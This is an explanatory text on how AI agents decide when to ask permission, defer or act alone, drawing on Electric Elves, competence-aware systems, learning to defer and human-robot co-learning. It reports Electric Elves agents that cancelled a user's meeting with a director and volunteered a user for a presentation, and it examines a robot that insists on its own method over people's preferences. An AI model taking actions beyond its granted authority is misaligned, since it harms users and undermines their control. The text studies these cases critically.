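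Suppose that moving an appointment gains 10 points if the user wants it moved and loses 40 if not. Asking first takes away 2 points for the interruption, and the assistant then does whatever the user wants. If p is the probability that the user wants the change, acting is worth 10p − 40(1 − p), asking is worth 10p − 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant should do nothing if p is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 95%, and act if it is higher. If the change is easy to undo and a mistake loses only 4 points, the assistant can act from 50% upwards. If a mistake loses 400, it should ask until it is 99.5% sure.

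Mirsky and colleagues recommend rules of this kind for today's agents and add that the rules would have to account for whether an action can be reversed, how uncertain its outcome is, and whether the user is available. The hardest quantity to obtain may be p. A language model can easily state a probability, but Mirsky and colleagues point out that expressing confidence is different from being able to tell correct judgements from mistakes. If the assistant says 97% in cases where it is right only 90% of the time, it will act when it should have asked, because at 90% acting is worth 5 points and asking is worth 7.

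Repeated requests also wear the user down, and by the thirtieth the user may be approving them without reading. Such a reply is worth less than its value in the calculation. Scerri and colleagues assumed that a user who answers is always right, which was reasonable for people saying whether they would be on time but is much less reasonable for someone approving a long series of actions by an agent whose work they haven't followed.

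Good timing can make asking less disruptive. An assistant that asks on Monday about a meeting on Thursday, and works on something else in the meantime, loses almost nothing by waiting. It can also collect several questions and ask them together. This is harder when one step depends on the answer to another, so before starting a long task, an agent should look for the decisions that will need approval.

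## How a machine learns the limits of its authority

To decide when to ask, the diary assistant needs some idea of how likely its owner is to want a change. Nobody can supply that probability on the first day, but the assistant can estimate it from how the owner responds to each change it proposes or makes. The owner may approve, refuse, correct the details, take over or do nothing.

### What a refusal means

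Suppose the assistant asks whether to move Thursday's dentist appointment and the owner says no. The appointment may have to stay on Thursday, the owner may have been on the phone and said no to get rid of the question, or the owner may want to handle medical appointments personally, in which case the assistant should not have offered. The assistant should learn something different in each case, but a program that records only "no" can't distinguish them. Mirsky and colleagues similarly distinguish feedback about one action, a wrong guess about the goal, a general preference and the boundaries of acceptable help, and they warn against treating these as interchangeable.

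The other signals are ambiguous too. An owner who approves a change may have considered it or just clicked without reading. A takeover shows that the person didn't want the machine to continue, but not that the machine would have failed. Corrections are more informative. If the owner changes the new time from two o'clock to three, the assistant was probably right to move the appointment and wrong only about the time. After a refusal, the assistant could offer three buttons: "wrong change", "bad moment" and "I'll do these myself". This takes the owner one more tap and removes much of the doubt about why they refused.

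### What went wrong with Electric Elves

The Friday agents at the University of Southern California were part of Electric Elves, a project intended to study how software agents coordinate. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall in *Electric Elves* that questions about autonomy, privacy and social norms came up only after almost a dozen agents were working in a real office.

The first version learned from examples, using a method that had worked in an earlier meeting scheduler. Whenever Friday faced a decision, it recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation and asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard program used the answers to the first question to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. The program then built a second tree from the other answers to determine when Friday should decide for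 itself.

Early tests were promising, but once the agents ran around the clock, one of them cancelled its user's meeting with the division director. Scerri and colleagues explain that this agent had generalised too far from its examples, as had the one that volunteered its user for an unwanted presentation. The second question made this mistake easy, because a user who says yes to "such decisions" after a chat with two colleagues has a certain kind of meeting in mind, and the decision tree has to infer which other meetings are of that kind. An ordinary decision tree also gives every mistake the same weight, so wrongly cancelling the director's meeting counts the same as wrongly cancelling the chat.

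Scerri and colleagues thought that the trees might eventually have learned to account for special cases and the harm done by bad decisions, but only from a very large amount of data. The designers instead specified in the software how harmful wrong and late decisions would be, had it plan transfers of control several steps ahead, and let users forbid particular actions. This was the right change, because users shouldn't have to lose several important meetings before an agent learns to protect them.

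### Competence-aware systems

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, combined learning with explicit costs and limits. Their machine can carry out each action at one of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | Who acts | What the machine can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person, by hand | No judgement of the machine's action |
| 1 | The machine, after the person approves | Approval or disapproval |
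| 2 | The machine, while the person supervises | An override, or none |
| 3 | The machine alone | Nothing |

An "autonomy profile" lists the levels the machine may use for each action in each situation. For example, a delivery robot might start at levels 0 and 1 for doors but be allowed level 3 in an empty corridor. Some limits are permanent, such as a law against autonomous driving near schools. Others are tentative, and the machine can ask the person to relax them.

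The machine also has a feedback model, which estimates how likely the person is to give each response. It uses this model to plan, choosing an action and a level at every step to minimize the total cost of reaching its goal. That total includes the cost of the action itself, the cost of operating at the chosen level, and the person's effort. If the machine asks at level 1, it predicts that it will go ahead with the estimated probability of approval and otherwise stay where it is. If it acts at level 2, it predicts that it will either complete the action or end up wherever the person would take it after an override.

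A later paper, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, gives costs for a simulated self-driving car. Driving by hand costs the person 10 points. Asking costs 2, plus 3 if the person refuses. Supervision costs 1, plus 10 if the person has to take over. Suppose that after a refusal the car has another manoeuvre that is just as good and that the person will accept. If q is the chance that the person objects to the first manoeuvre, asking costs 2 + 3q and acting under supervision costs 1 + 10q:

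| Chance of objection | Ask first | Act under supervision | Person drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.06 | 1.20 | 10 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.90 | 4.00 | 10 |
| 60% | 3.80 | 7.00 | 10 |

The car should ask first once the chance of an objection exceeds one in seven. If it has no alternative and the person must drive after a refusal, asking costs 2 + 13q, which is always more than acting under supervision. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the car can do something useful with a "no". (These costs leave out the chance that the person reacts too late, which could easily reverse the result.)

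Basich and colleagues define a machine's competence as the level of autonomy that would be best if it knew exactly how the person responds. Competence therefore depends on the person as well as the machine. The same car is less competent with a nervous supervisor who keeps grabbing the wheel, and it may do better to ask that person before acting.

To find out whether a higher level would be cheaper, the machine has to try it, which could be dangerous. Under "gated exploration", it considers only levels next to those it already has, and it must get the person's permission before adding one. Basich and colleagues prove that if the person would accept all the starting levels, the machine will never use a level that the person would reject. They also prove that the machine will eventually settle on the best level everywhere, under four main conditions:

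- The person nearly always responds in the same way to the same situation.
- The person's pattern of responses stays the same, or at least settles down.
- The machine keeps getting responses for every combination of situation and action.
- The machine can reach the best level through neighbouring levels that the person would allow.

With enough responses, the machine's estimates approach the person's true rates of approval and override, so the level that scores best on the estimates also scores best on the true rates. The proof doesn't show that this level is safe. For example, if a supervisor overestimates how well a robot handles ice, the robot will learn to cross icy paths alone.

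### Testing the idea on robots and cars

In the 2020 experiments, a simulated robot delivered packages on a campus with crosswalks and coloured doors. The colours indicated which doors it was allowed to open, but their meaning changed from building to building, so the robot had to learn it from a simulated person. On a single repeated route, its choice of levels changed as follows:

| Share of actions at | First delivery | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
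|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (person acts) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Level 1 (asks first) | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2 (supervised) | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3 (alone) | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By delivery 150, after about 275 responses, the robot used the best level in almost all the situations it could still reach. Across the whole campus, the share of situations in which it did so stayed at about 90%, because the robot had no reason to visit the others. When the start and destination changed with each delivery, that share approached 100%, but this took about 450 deliveries and 375 responses.

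The 2022 experiments added a car navigating a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. The car learned to choose routes as well as levels, and avoided the town centre and the university, where it would have needed a lot of help because of pedestrians and blocked views. When the simulated person gave the right response only 80% of the time, the car needed roughly twice as many responses as it did with more consistent people.

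Real people are harder to predict. Basich and colleagues compared two safety drivers' takeovers of a prototype car, by braking or accelerating, with eleven features of the situation that the car's model used. For one driver, no feature had a correlation above 0.4 in either direction with any kind of takeover. For the other, the strongest correlation was 0.55. Some features that mattered for one driver hardly mattered for the other.

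A person's responses can look random when they depend on something missing from the machine's model. Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and its model doesn't distinguish the two kinds. A supervisor who correctly approves only the push doors will seem to approve doors at random. Similarly, a driver embarrassed about holding up a queue may take over from a car that is waiting safely behind a parked truck. A car that doesn't take the queue into account may learn to treat waiting as a mistake.

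Basich and colleagues therefore added a step that looks for situations where the machine has plenty of responses but still can't predict the next one. It then tests whether other information the machine already collects, such as the weather or the presence of a vehicle behind, would improve the prediction. They tried this with simulated drivers who were cautious, considerate of other traffic or in a hurry. When passing an obstacle, the car reached the best level in all or nearly all the situations it encountered, with fewer than 50 responses. Without the step, it often left the driving to the person in situations it could have handled. The method works only if the machine's data include the missing information, and sensors can't directly detect feelings such as embarrassment.

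These experiments show that the method can find the right level when a person behaves roughly as the model assumes. Apart from the takeover data, all the people were simulated, so the experiments provide little evidence about how many responses a real supervisor would have to give.

### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a program either classifies a case itself or passes it to an expert, for example when checking chest X-rays for pneumonia. Systems that could decline to answer date back to the 1950s. Learning to defer, developed from 2018 onwards, also takes into account how good the expert is.

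As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain, such a system has two parts. A classifier, h, predicts the answer, and a "rejector", r, decides who answers. The rejector's output is 0 if the classifier should answer and 1 if the expert should. Training tries to minimise the average of

(1 − r) × [h is wrong] + r × [the expert is wrong]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about this case as the classifier. If the classifier is 80% sure of its diagnosis and the radiologist is right about 88% of similar scans, the radiologist should decide. But a classifier that is only 60% sure should still answer if the radiologist is right about just 55% of such scans. Being uncertain isn't a sufficient reason to hand over a decision.

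This quantity is hard to minimise directly, so developers commonly treat "defer" as one more possible answer. Each training example raises the score of the correct diagnosis, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert got that example right.

This training requires both the expert's answers and the correct ones. A hospital may be able to get the correct answers from later tests, but there is no comparable source for whether to move a lunch. A competence-aware system avoids the problem by treating the person's response as correct, so it also learns the person's mistakes.

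*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers systems that can choose among several experts, each with its own consultation cost. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses the cost of consulting experts during training, which earlier methods had mostly ignored.

Mou and colleagues dropped the assumption that an expert is equally reliable all day. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases that the radiologists correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system therefore considers whether the expert's recent decisions were right. It was more accurate than standard learning to defer at classifying images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, although some reproduced the changes in accuracy of real people labelling images.

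### How many approvals are enough

If a wanted change gains 10 points and an unwanted one loses 40, the diary assistant should act without asking only if the owner would object less than 5% of the time. To find how many approvals would establish this, suppose the owner objects to exactly 5% of such changes. The chance of n approvals in a row is then 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. After 59 approvals and no objections, the assistant can be 95% confident that the objection rate is below 5%, in the sense that a run like this would happen less than one time in twenty if the rate were 5% or higher.

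For any objection rate r, the number needed is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), rounded up. Dividing 3 by r gives nearly the same result.

| Objection rate to rule out | Approvals needed, with no objection |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.5% or more | 598 |

The last row applies if a mistake loses 400 points instead of 40. If the owner objects once, the assistant needs 93 responses instead of 59 to rule out an objection rate of 5%. It has to fix this rule in advance. If it restarts the count after every objection, it will eventually get 59 responses in a row without one, whatever the true rate. With an objection rate of 6%, this takes about 625 changes on average.

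The approvals also have to be for the same kind of change. Suppose that 4% of the appointments the assistant wants to move are medical, and that the owner would reject all of these moves and approve all the others. The overall objection rate is 4%, low enough for the assistant to act alone, but the assistant would be wrong about every medical appointment. There is also a 9% chance that none of the first 59 proposals involves a medical appointment, so the assistant might get its authority without learning of the problem.

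Counting approvals separately for each kind of decision solves this but takes much longer. The assistant needs 12 weeks to collect 59 approvals if there are five routine changes a week, but almost five years if there is one medical appointment a month. For rare decisions, it's better for the owner to state a rule than to wait for the assistant to learn one.

The campus robot managed with about 275 responses for a whole route, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a 1% objection rate for a single kind of action. Its job was easier because it only had to find the lowest-cost level and could apply what it learned in one place to similar places. A team that wants to rule out rare but serious mistakes needs far more evidence than that.

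### When the machine stops asking

After 59 approvals, the assistant starts moving routine appointments by itself and stops receiving approvals and refusals. Similarly, in the 2020 simulation of a car passing an obstacle, the car received no more information from the person once it had learned to do the whole manoeuvre at level 3. This was harmless because nothing in the simulation changed, but the owner of a diary may change jobs, and the developer may replace the assistant's model.

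A machine can also stop asking too early. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that answers questions and sends some of its answers to human experts for checking. The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert checks it. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time when it reports a certain level of confidence. There is a 34% chance that the first three answers checked at that level are all right. A system that relies only on these three results will estimate the model's accuracy at 100%, stop sending such answers to experts, and never find out about the errors. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because a system that underestimates the model keeps asking and gets more evidence.

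As a remedy, Saketos and colleagues propose acting on a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the evidence. For a run of 1,000 questions, their formula gives about 5% after three correct answers out of three, 86% after 59 out of 59, and 97% after 299 out of 299. The system asks an expert if this estimate is below a threshold. The threshold is lower when more questions are already waiting, so the system asks less readily when the experts are busy. Saketos and colleagues prove that the extra loss from having to learn is close to the lowest possible, and they tested the method on mathematical and medical questions.

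Their method assumes that the experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. It therefore prevents premature optimism but doesn't detect later changes in accuracy. The owner could detect these by continuing to review a random sample of the changes that the assistant makes alone. If the assistant submits one change in twenty for review and the objection rate has risen to 20%, the first 14 reviews have a 96% chance of including an objection. But the assistant makes about 280 changes in that time, so this works only for frequent actions whose mistakes do little harm. The sample has to be random because the owner won't see the assistant's confident mistakes if it submits only the changes it is unsure about.

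For rarer actions, the team can use the working agreement's lifespan. The assistant's authority might expire after three months, or whenever the developer changes the model, after which the assistant would have to ask again for a while. If an action can't be undone, reviewing it afterwards is too late, so the assistant should keep asking however good its record is.

### Whether the person can take over

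A machine that hands over a decision should also assess whether the person can deal with it. Basich and colleagues suggest one permanent limit of this kind, that a car may not hand control to a drowsy driver. In *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) uses the term "artificial trust" for a machine's assessment of how far it can rely on a person.

*Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) divides the assessment into whether the person is able to do the task, whether they are willing to, and whether circumstances allow it. In the warehouse, the officer is able and willing to decide about the next room, but the dead radio link prevents it. Learning-to-defer methods usually estimate only how likely the expert is to be right, so they could send a case to an accurate radiologist who is unavailable.

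Willingness depends on the task and on the person's role in it. Someone may be willing to carry a light box alone but not with a robot, yet want the robot's help with a heavy one. Centeio Jorge and colleagues built a table for recording such differences when designing a team. They discussed it with four people in two interviews and with five experts in a focus group, using a search-and-rescue scenario. The participants saw potential in it, but the researchers didn't test whether teams designed with the table work better.

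Willingness is hard for a machine to infer from behaviour. In Centeio Jorge's research, people often chose tasks by weighing the reward against the time and effort involved, so someone who declines to take over may still be capable of doing so. Centeio Jorge suggests that the machine could ask people what they can do and what they are willing to do. In one of the studies, participants wanted machines to consider their willingness only when the work wasn't critical. In urgent work, they cared most about efficiency. A fire crew could therefore discuss preferences before the search and leave them out of decisions during it.

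Centeio Jorge warns that machines could harm people or undermine their autonomy by judging them. A wrong judgement may also persist, because a machine that stops relying on someone stops getting evidence about them. Mou and colleagues built a system that gets feedback on whether an expert was right only when it passes them a case. Until then, it keeps using the last result. If a tired radiologist makes a mistake just before lunch and the system stops passing them cases, it gets no new result to show that they have recovered. It may still predict the recovery if its training data included the same pattern. Otherwise, the radiologist has to be able to see the system's estimate and ask for cases again.

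## How people and machines learn those limits together

The proof that a competence-aware system finds the best level of autonomy assumes that the person's responses eventually settle down. But people keep learning about a machine for as long as they work with it, and the machine can change too, so each may act on outdated knowledge of the other. An operator who sees the warehouse robot miss a victim in thick smoke may start refusing the kinds of entry they approved last week, while the robot still acts on those approvals. Meanwhile, the robot may have learned to search more slowly in smoke, which would make the refusals unnecessary.

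### What counts as co-learning

In co-learning, a person and a machine both change through working together, each learning about the task and the other. Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, add that the partners learn about themselves and how to divide the work.

Sometimes only one side learns. A diary assistant may learn that its owner dislikes early meetings while the owner learns nothing about the assistant, or an operator may take a course on a robot whose rules are fixed. Ahlberg, Axelsson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Co-adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation* that users of traditional computer interfaces likewise adapt to what the system expects, while the system doesn't adapt to them.

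*Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) distinguishes co-adaptation from co-learning. In co-adaptation, the person and the machine both change over seconds to hours, but the new behaviour may disappear when the situation changes. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, has improvement as an explicit goal, and leaves behaviour or knowledge that lasts. *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (van Zoelen, 2025) describes co-learning as co-adaptation plus communication about what works, so that the partners build up a shared record.

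| Process | Who changes | What lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A machine adapts to a person | The machine | Its model of that person |
| A person trains on a machine | The person | Their knowledge of the machine |
| Co-adaptation | Both | Possibly nothing |
| Co-learning | Both | Knowledge that both can use again |

A language-model assistant usually takes account of its owner's corrections within a conversation, because they are part of the text it works from. If the software saves nothing, the next conversation starts without them, and only the owner has learned from what went wrong.

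### Why two learners can fail where one would succeed

Suppose a firefighter and the robot have to get through a series of narrow doorways. They do well only if exactly one leads. If both lead, they block the doorway, and if both follow, nobody moves. Each uses a sensible rule, choosing whatever would have worked given the other's last move. Both start by leading.

| Doorway | Firefighter | Robot | Result |
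|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leads | Leads | They block the doorway |
| 2 | Follows | Follows | Nobody moves |
| 3 | Leads | Leads | They block the doorway |
| 4 | Follows | Follows | Nobody moves |

This goes on forever because each partner corrects for a move that the other is about to abandon. Either rule would succeed at the second doorway if the other partner never changed.

The cycle ends if one of them learns more slowly. If the robot reconsiders only after every second doorway, it still leads at doorway 2, while the firefighter has switched to following. Their roles now fit, and under their rules neither has a reason to change after that.

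More generally, suppose that after each failure the firefighter switches with probability p and the robot with probability q. They succeed at the next doorway if exactly one of them switches, which has probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

| Firefighter switches | Robot switches | Chance of success at the next doorway | Average number of doorways needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | They never succeed |
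| 90% | 90% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 1.2 |

Two equally slow learners do as badly as two equally fast ones, so a difference in learning speed helps most. But when both partners start by leading, the one that switches becomes the follower. The slower learner therefore usually ends up leading, even if it is the worse leader.

The team could instead adopt a fixed tie-break, such as "if we both did the same thing, the firefighter leads next". This ends the cycle at the second doorway but ignores who is better suited to lead. An explicit agreement can account for that. For example, the robot might lead wherever the smoke is too thick for the firefighter to see, and the firefighter everywhere else. The two then need a common test for thick smoke, or they may both lead again.

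### Switching roles

Members of human teams sometimes practise each other's jobs, which trainers call cross-training. In 2013, Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah tried this with people and a robot. The person's job was to place screws and the robot's was to drill them, but they repeatedly swapped during training in a virtual environment. The robot learned to predict where the next screw would go while the person placed them, and how the person would like it to drill while the person did the drilling.

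In a study of 36 people, Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training with a standard method in which the person rewarded or punished the robot's actions. When they then did the task with a real robot, the cross-trained teams spent 71% more time with both partners moving at once. The people in those teams also spent 41% less time idle and trusted the robot more.

A likely reason is that a demonstration contains more information than a grade. The robot can't learn from "bad" what would have been good, much as the diary assistant can't learn from a refusal why its owner refused. But this makes the result harder to interpret as evidence for co-learning, because the robot might have improved just as much from watching demonstrations by someone who learned nothing about its job.

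### Estimating how far a person will adapt

Nikolaidis and other colleagues then studied cases where the robot's method is better than the person's. In their experiments of 2016 and 2017, a person and a robot carried a table out of a room and could turn it in either of two directions. One direction gave the robot a clearer view of the door, but the person might start turning the table the other way.

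The robot used a model of how people adapt, which assumes that they remember only the last few moves. If the robot has kept using a different method from the person's, the person switches to the robot's method with a certain probability, which the researchers call adaptability. The robot estimated this probability from what the person did.

Suppose half of all people are adaptable and switch 80% of the time when the robot insists, while the other half are stubborn and switch only 10% of the time. (These and the following numbers are invented.) Insisting takes 2 seconds each time, and the better method saves 10.

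| Refusals so far | Chance that the person is adaptable | Chance that they switch next time | Expected saving from insisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 4.5 s |
| 1 | 18% | 23% | 2.3 s |
| 2 | 5% | 13% | 1.3 s |

The robot should insist twice and then give way, because a third attempt would take more time than it is likely to save. In the researchers' own model, the robot likewise guides adaptable people toward the better method and goes along with stubborn ones to keep their trust.

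In the experiments, teams did better with this robot than with one that only adapted to the person, and people's trust in it stayed high. The researchers got similar results in 2017 when people steered a robot arm that could partly override them. However, only the person could discover a better method. The robot already had a ranking of the methods and learned only whether the person would accept the better one.

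### What happens when both sides adapt

Van Zoelen objects that research of this kind mostly reports how well teams perform and rarely examines how they reach that performance. Van Zoelen's own experiments study that process.

In *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2021), 18 people searched an area with a robot on a leash. The study treats pulling the leash as leading and letting it go slack as following. The researchers coded videos of the participants and found four kinds of behaviour: stable situations, sudden adaptations, gradual adaptations and active negotiations. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, so the study is evidence about how people adapt but not about how a learning machine does.

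For *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen and colleagues gave the robot a real learning program. A participant and a simulated robot had to dig an earthquake victim out of a pile of rocks. The robot could lift or break large rocks. The participant could lift only small ones but, unlike the robot, could foresee which rocks would fall. The robot learned by reinforcement, trying out actions and favouring those that earned more reward, with penalties for taking a long time and for harming the victim. To keep the problem simple, the researchers gave it just three strategies: pick up everything, deal mainly with large rocks, or break rocks.

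Twenty-four people took part, and the researchers excluded two from the analysis. Each played one level five times and then a harder one three times. Ratings of how smoothly the partners worked together fell in the second and third rounds, when the robot was trying out its less obvious strategies. The ratings then recovered, fell again when the harder level began, and recovered once more.

The researchers identified 23 recurring patterns. Five were stable ways of working, such as alternating between acting and waiting for the robot. The other 18 were sudden adaptations, often in response to a surprise. Teams in the leash experiment also tended to keep to one way of working until something made them switch. A machine that averages a person's behaviour over many rounds would be slow to detect such a switch.

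Eight people didn't adjust to the robot at all, six learned to balance acting with waiting, and seven guided it by standing on the rocks they wanted it to lift or break. The robot learned to lift and break large rocks earlier with the people who guided it than with the others. Van Zoelen and colleagues take this as a sign that the person's learning helped the robot's, but they did not test the difference statistically. The robot's behaviour may instead have helped the person learn, since a robot that happens to break rocks more often gives its partner more chances to guide it.

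After eight rounds it was still unclear whether the robots or their partners had settled on a strategy. Van Zoelen and colleagues concluded that settling on one is the wrong aim when the task keeps changing, and that a machine should store short sequences that have worked and reuse them where they fit.

In a later experiment in van Zoelen's thesis, a person and a physical robot arm learned together to hand over objects. The researchers set five requirements for co-learning: a shared goal, learning at the same time, dependence on each other, the ability to adapt, and behaviour the partner could understand. Only three of the six pairs met all five, so putting two learners together does not guarantee co-learning.

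### From habit to agreement

A habit is more useful when the team knows it has one. Suppose the robot has learned to stop whenever smoke blocks its camera, and the operator has learned to check where the crews are when it stops. After several searches, the operator notices this pattern, names it a "smoke stop", and records when it happens and what each of them does. Later, when the robot stops in harmless steam, the team can change the entry instead of waiting for both sides to unlearn the habit.

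Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues designed a tool for this in *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns* (2023). It has a fixed vocabulary of terms for people, robots, objects, places and actions, which the software can process. The user drags blocks with these terms into two boxes, "Situation" and "What we do". For example, the user can record that when a pile contains both small and large rocks, the person clears some small ones and then waits for the robot to clear large ones.

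The two boxes correspond to the antecedent and the consequent of a working agreement. A recorded pattern becomes an agreement once it also specifies who owes the behaviour to whom, how long it applies, and whether both sides accept it. Without these terms, a person who stops waiting may just have changed habits, and the robot has no grounds for treating the change as a breach.

Ten students tested the tool by watching 14 clips from the rock-clearing experiment and recording the patterns they saw. Most of their descriptions made sense and at least partly matched the researchers' own. But the students had trouble describing how the person directed the robot, and often wrote down what the person and the robot each did without connecting the two. They also often recorded that the robot waited but left out the times when the person had to wait for it.

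### Whether making patterns explicit helps

Van Zoelen then gave a version of this tool, the Collaboration Book, to people working with a simulated robot, and compared them with teams that didn't have it. Once someone had recorded a pattern, the robot could carry it out whenever the situation matched. Teams with the book improved more over time, but the advantage disappeared in more complex situations. This is the most direct evidence that making habits explicit can improve performance, though perhaps only in fairly simple work.

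Participants with the book also rated the collaboration much more highly. But they used the book to direct the robot, which disrupted the mutual adaptation seen in the other teams. The better performance may therefore have come partly from people giving clearer orders.

Understanding a partner better doesn't necessarily make a team more effective either. Van den Bosch and colleagues had 45 people rescue earthquake victims with a simulated robot. Each side lacked some of the facts it needed. For instance, only the robot could tell when another earthquake was coming, and only the participant knew that it takes two to carry a severely wounded victim. Twenty-two participants had to learn from what the robot did, such as going to stand in a doorway. The other 23 also got messages that explained the robot's behaviour, asked them to do something, or prompted them to think about why the robot was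 acting that way.

| What participants knew or had noticed | With messages (23 people) | Without messages (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How to tell that an earthquake was coming | 18 | 8 |
| Where to take shelter | 20 | 9 |
| That mud slowed the robot down | 15 | 7 |

The teams with messages did not perform better, and their members didn't rate the collaboration as more fluent. They reported more mental effort, at 9.7 against 6.6 on a 20-point scale. Many participants found the task simple and felt little time pressure, so extra knowledge may not have been able to help much. The researchers had scripted the robot's learning, so the experiment tests only the human half of co-learning.

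An earlier study by Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022), *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, had a similar outcome. People understood the robot better, but the team didn't collaborate more fluently or perform better. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, participants treated the robot as a tool and didn't realise that learning together would benefit the team. A team should therefore concentrate on recording patterns that would change what somebody does next.

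### Language models and learning that lasts

A team can describe a pattern to a language model in ordinary words, and the two sides can even develop new words together. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play a game that required them to develop an artificial language for referring to things. The vocabularies that people developed with each other differed slightly from those that models developed with each other. When people played with models, the vocabularies were more like those of people. Agreeing on a word is much easier than agreeing on who may cancel a meeting, but the result is encouraging for teams that need shared names for their habits.

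Mirsky and colleagues list two-way learning among the open challenges for today's agents. They want researchers to measure changes in both people and agents, including whether people keep their knowledge and skills after the assistance ends. An agent that finishes every task may leave its user with misconceptions or unable to manage alone. The rescue experiments of 2021 and 2025 could not detect this because each person took part in only one session.

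Another difficulty is separating what each partner has learned from what they have learned about each other. Van Zoelen and colleagues suggest pairing the robot with a simulated person as a baseline. Mirsky and colleagues accept simulated partners for finding problems but not as a substitute for evidence from people. A researcher could also mix the teams after training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search takes the following times:

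| Team | Search time |
|---|---|
| New person, new robot | 20 minutes |
| Experienced person, new robot | 17 minutes |
| New person, experienced robot | 16 minutes |
| Both experienced, but with other partners | 13 minutes |
| Both experienced, with each other | 10 minutes |

Seven of the ten minutes saved come from skills that each side can take to a new partner. The other three come from what these two have learned about each other, and the team would lose those three minutes if the robot were replaced. Repeating the test a month later would show how much of each saving had lasted.

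### When people learn the wrong limits

A machine that learns with a person also influences what that person learns. Suppose the diary assistant is bad at rearranging lunches. After a few mistakes, the owner stops asking it to move them, and eventually stops arranging lunches in busy weeks. The assistant's record shows fewer and fewer refusals because the owner has changed their life to fit a weakness in the software, much as some Friday users began arriving early for meetings. The record would look similar if the assistant had learned the owner's limits.

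The doorway example shows that this can happen without anyone intending harm. The slower learner usually ends up leading, and a product that its developer updates twice a year may learn far more slowly than the person using it. The robot that carried tables was designed to change people's minds. In the calculation above, it gives way to someone who refuses twice but uses its own method every time with someone who yields at once. People least inclined to argue may therefore end up furthest from what they wanted.

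Defenders of such robots can reply that a good human colleague would also press for a better method. Van Zoelen argues that a machine can be a true team partner only if people accept that it is superior in some respects. This is reasonable for carrying a table, because the shared goal is to get it through the door and anyone can check which method works better. It is less convincing for managing a diary, because the owner may prefer a long lunch to an efficient week and the assistant has no independent way to show that they are wrong.

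Writing the patterns down helps, because people can object only to a limit they know about. The people with the Collaboration Book didn't become passive. But a record can also hide how a person has adapted. For example, some students left out the time people spent waiting for the robot, which is the part of the pattern a critic would want to examine.

Mirsky and colleagues insist that an agent's growing autonomy should not replace respect for the limits its user has chosen. To apply this, the owner could write down their limits before using the assistant and compare that list with their current limits every few months. Some changes will be sensible, because people discover that they care less about routine meetings than they thought. For each change, the owner can ask what they would let a competent human assistant do. If they would happily let a human rearrange their lunches, a new limit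 that stops the software from doing so reflects a fault in the software, which the developer should fix.

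## Knowing when authority will shift

Even a limit that suits both the person and the machine can cause an accident if the person doesn't see a shift coming. In the warehouse, the officer has accepted that the robot may enter a room after 60 seconds without a signal. But if the officer thinks the link rarely fails, they may still send a crew to the storeroom, assuming that the robot is waiting outside. The officer needs to know both the rule and how often it will apply.

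### What a calibrated expectation is

An expectation about authority is calibrated if the expected chance of a shift in a given kind of situation matches how often authority shifts in such situations. Meteorologists judge forecasts the same way. It should rain on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

An expectation about when authority will shift is different from trust. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) divide trust in a teammate into capability (whether it can do the job now), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it keeps to the team's goals and to legal and moral limits). An officer could rate the robot highly on all three without knowing when it will take over, while an operator who distrusts it may know exactly when. Expectations and trust can also change separately. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI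 Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which people could make better decisions with an AI system once they knew how it performed on particular kinds of cases, but their ratings of trust in it did not change significantly.

People also need to know when control will shift, not just who has it now. A driver can see from the dashboard that the car is steering without knowing that it will hand back control at the roadworks around the bend. Someone can also understand how a machine works without knowing when it will need help. The engineer who designed the robot's radio can explain why steel blocks a signal, but an operator who has run fifty searches may have a better idea of how often the link fails in this building.

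### Right on average and wrong in the smoke

Suppose the operator has done 100 runs with the robot, and authority shifted in eight of them. The operator therefore expects a shift in 8% of runs, whatever the conditions.

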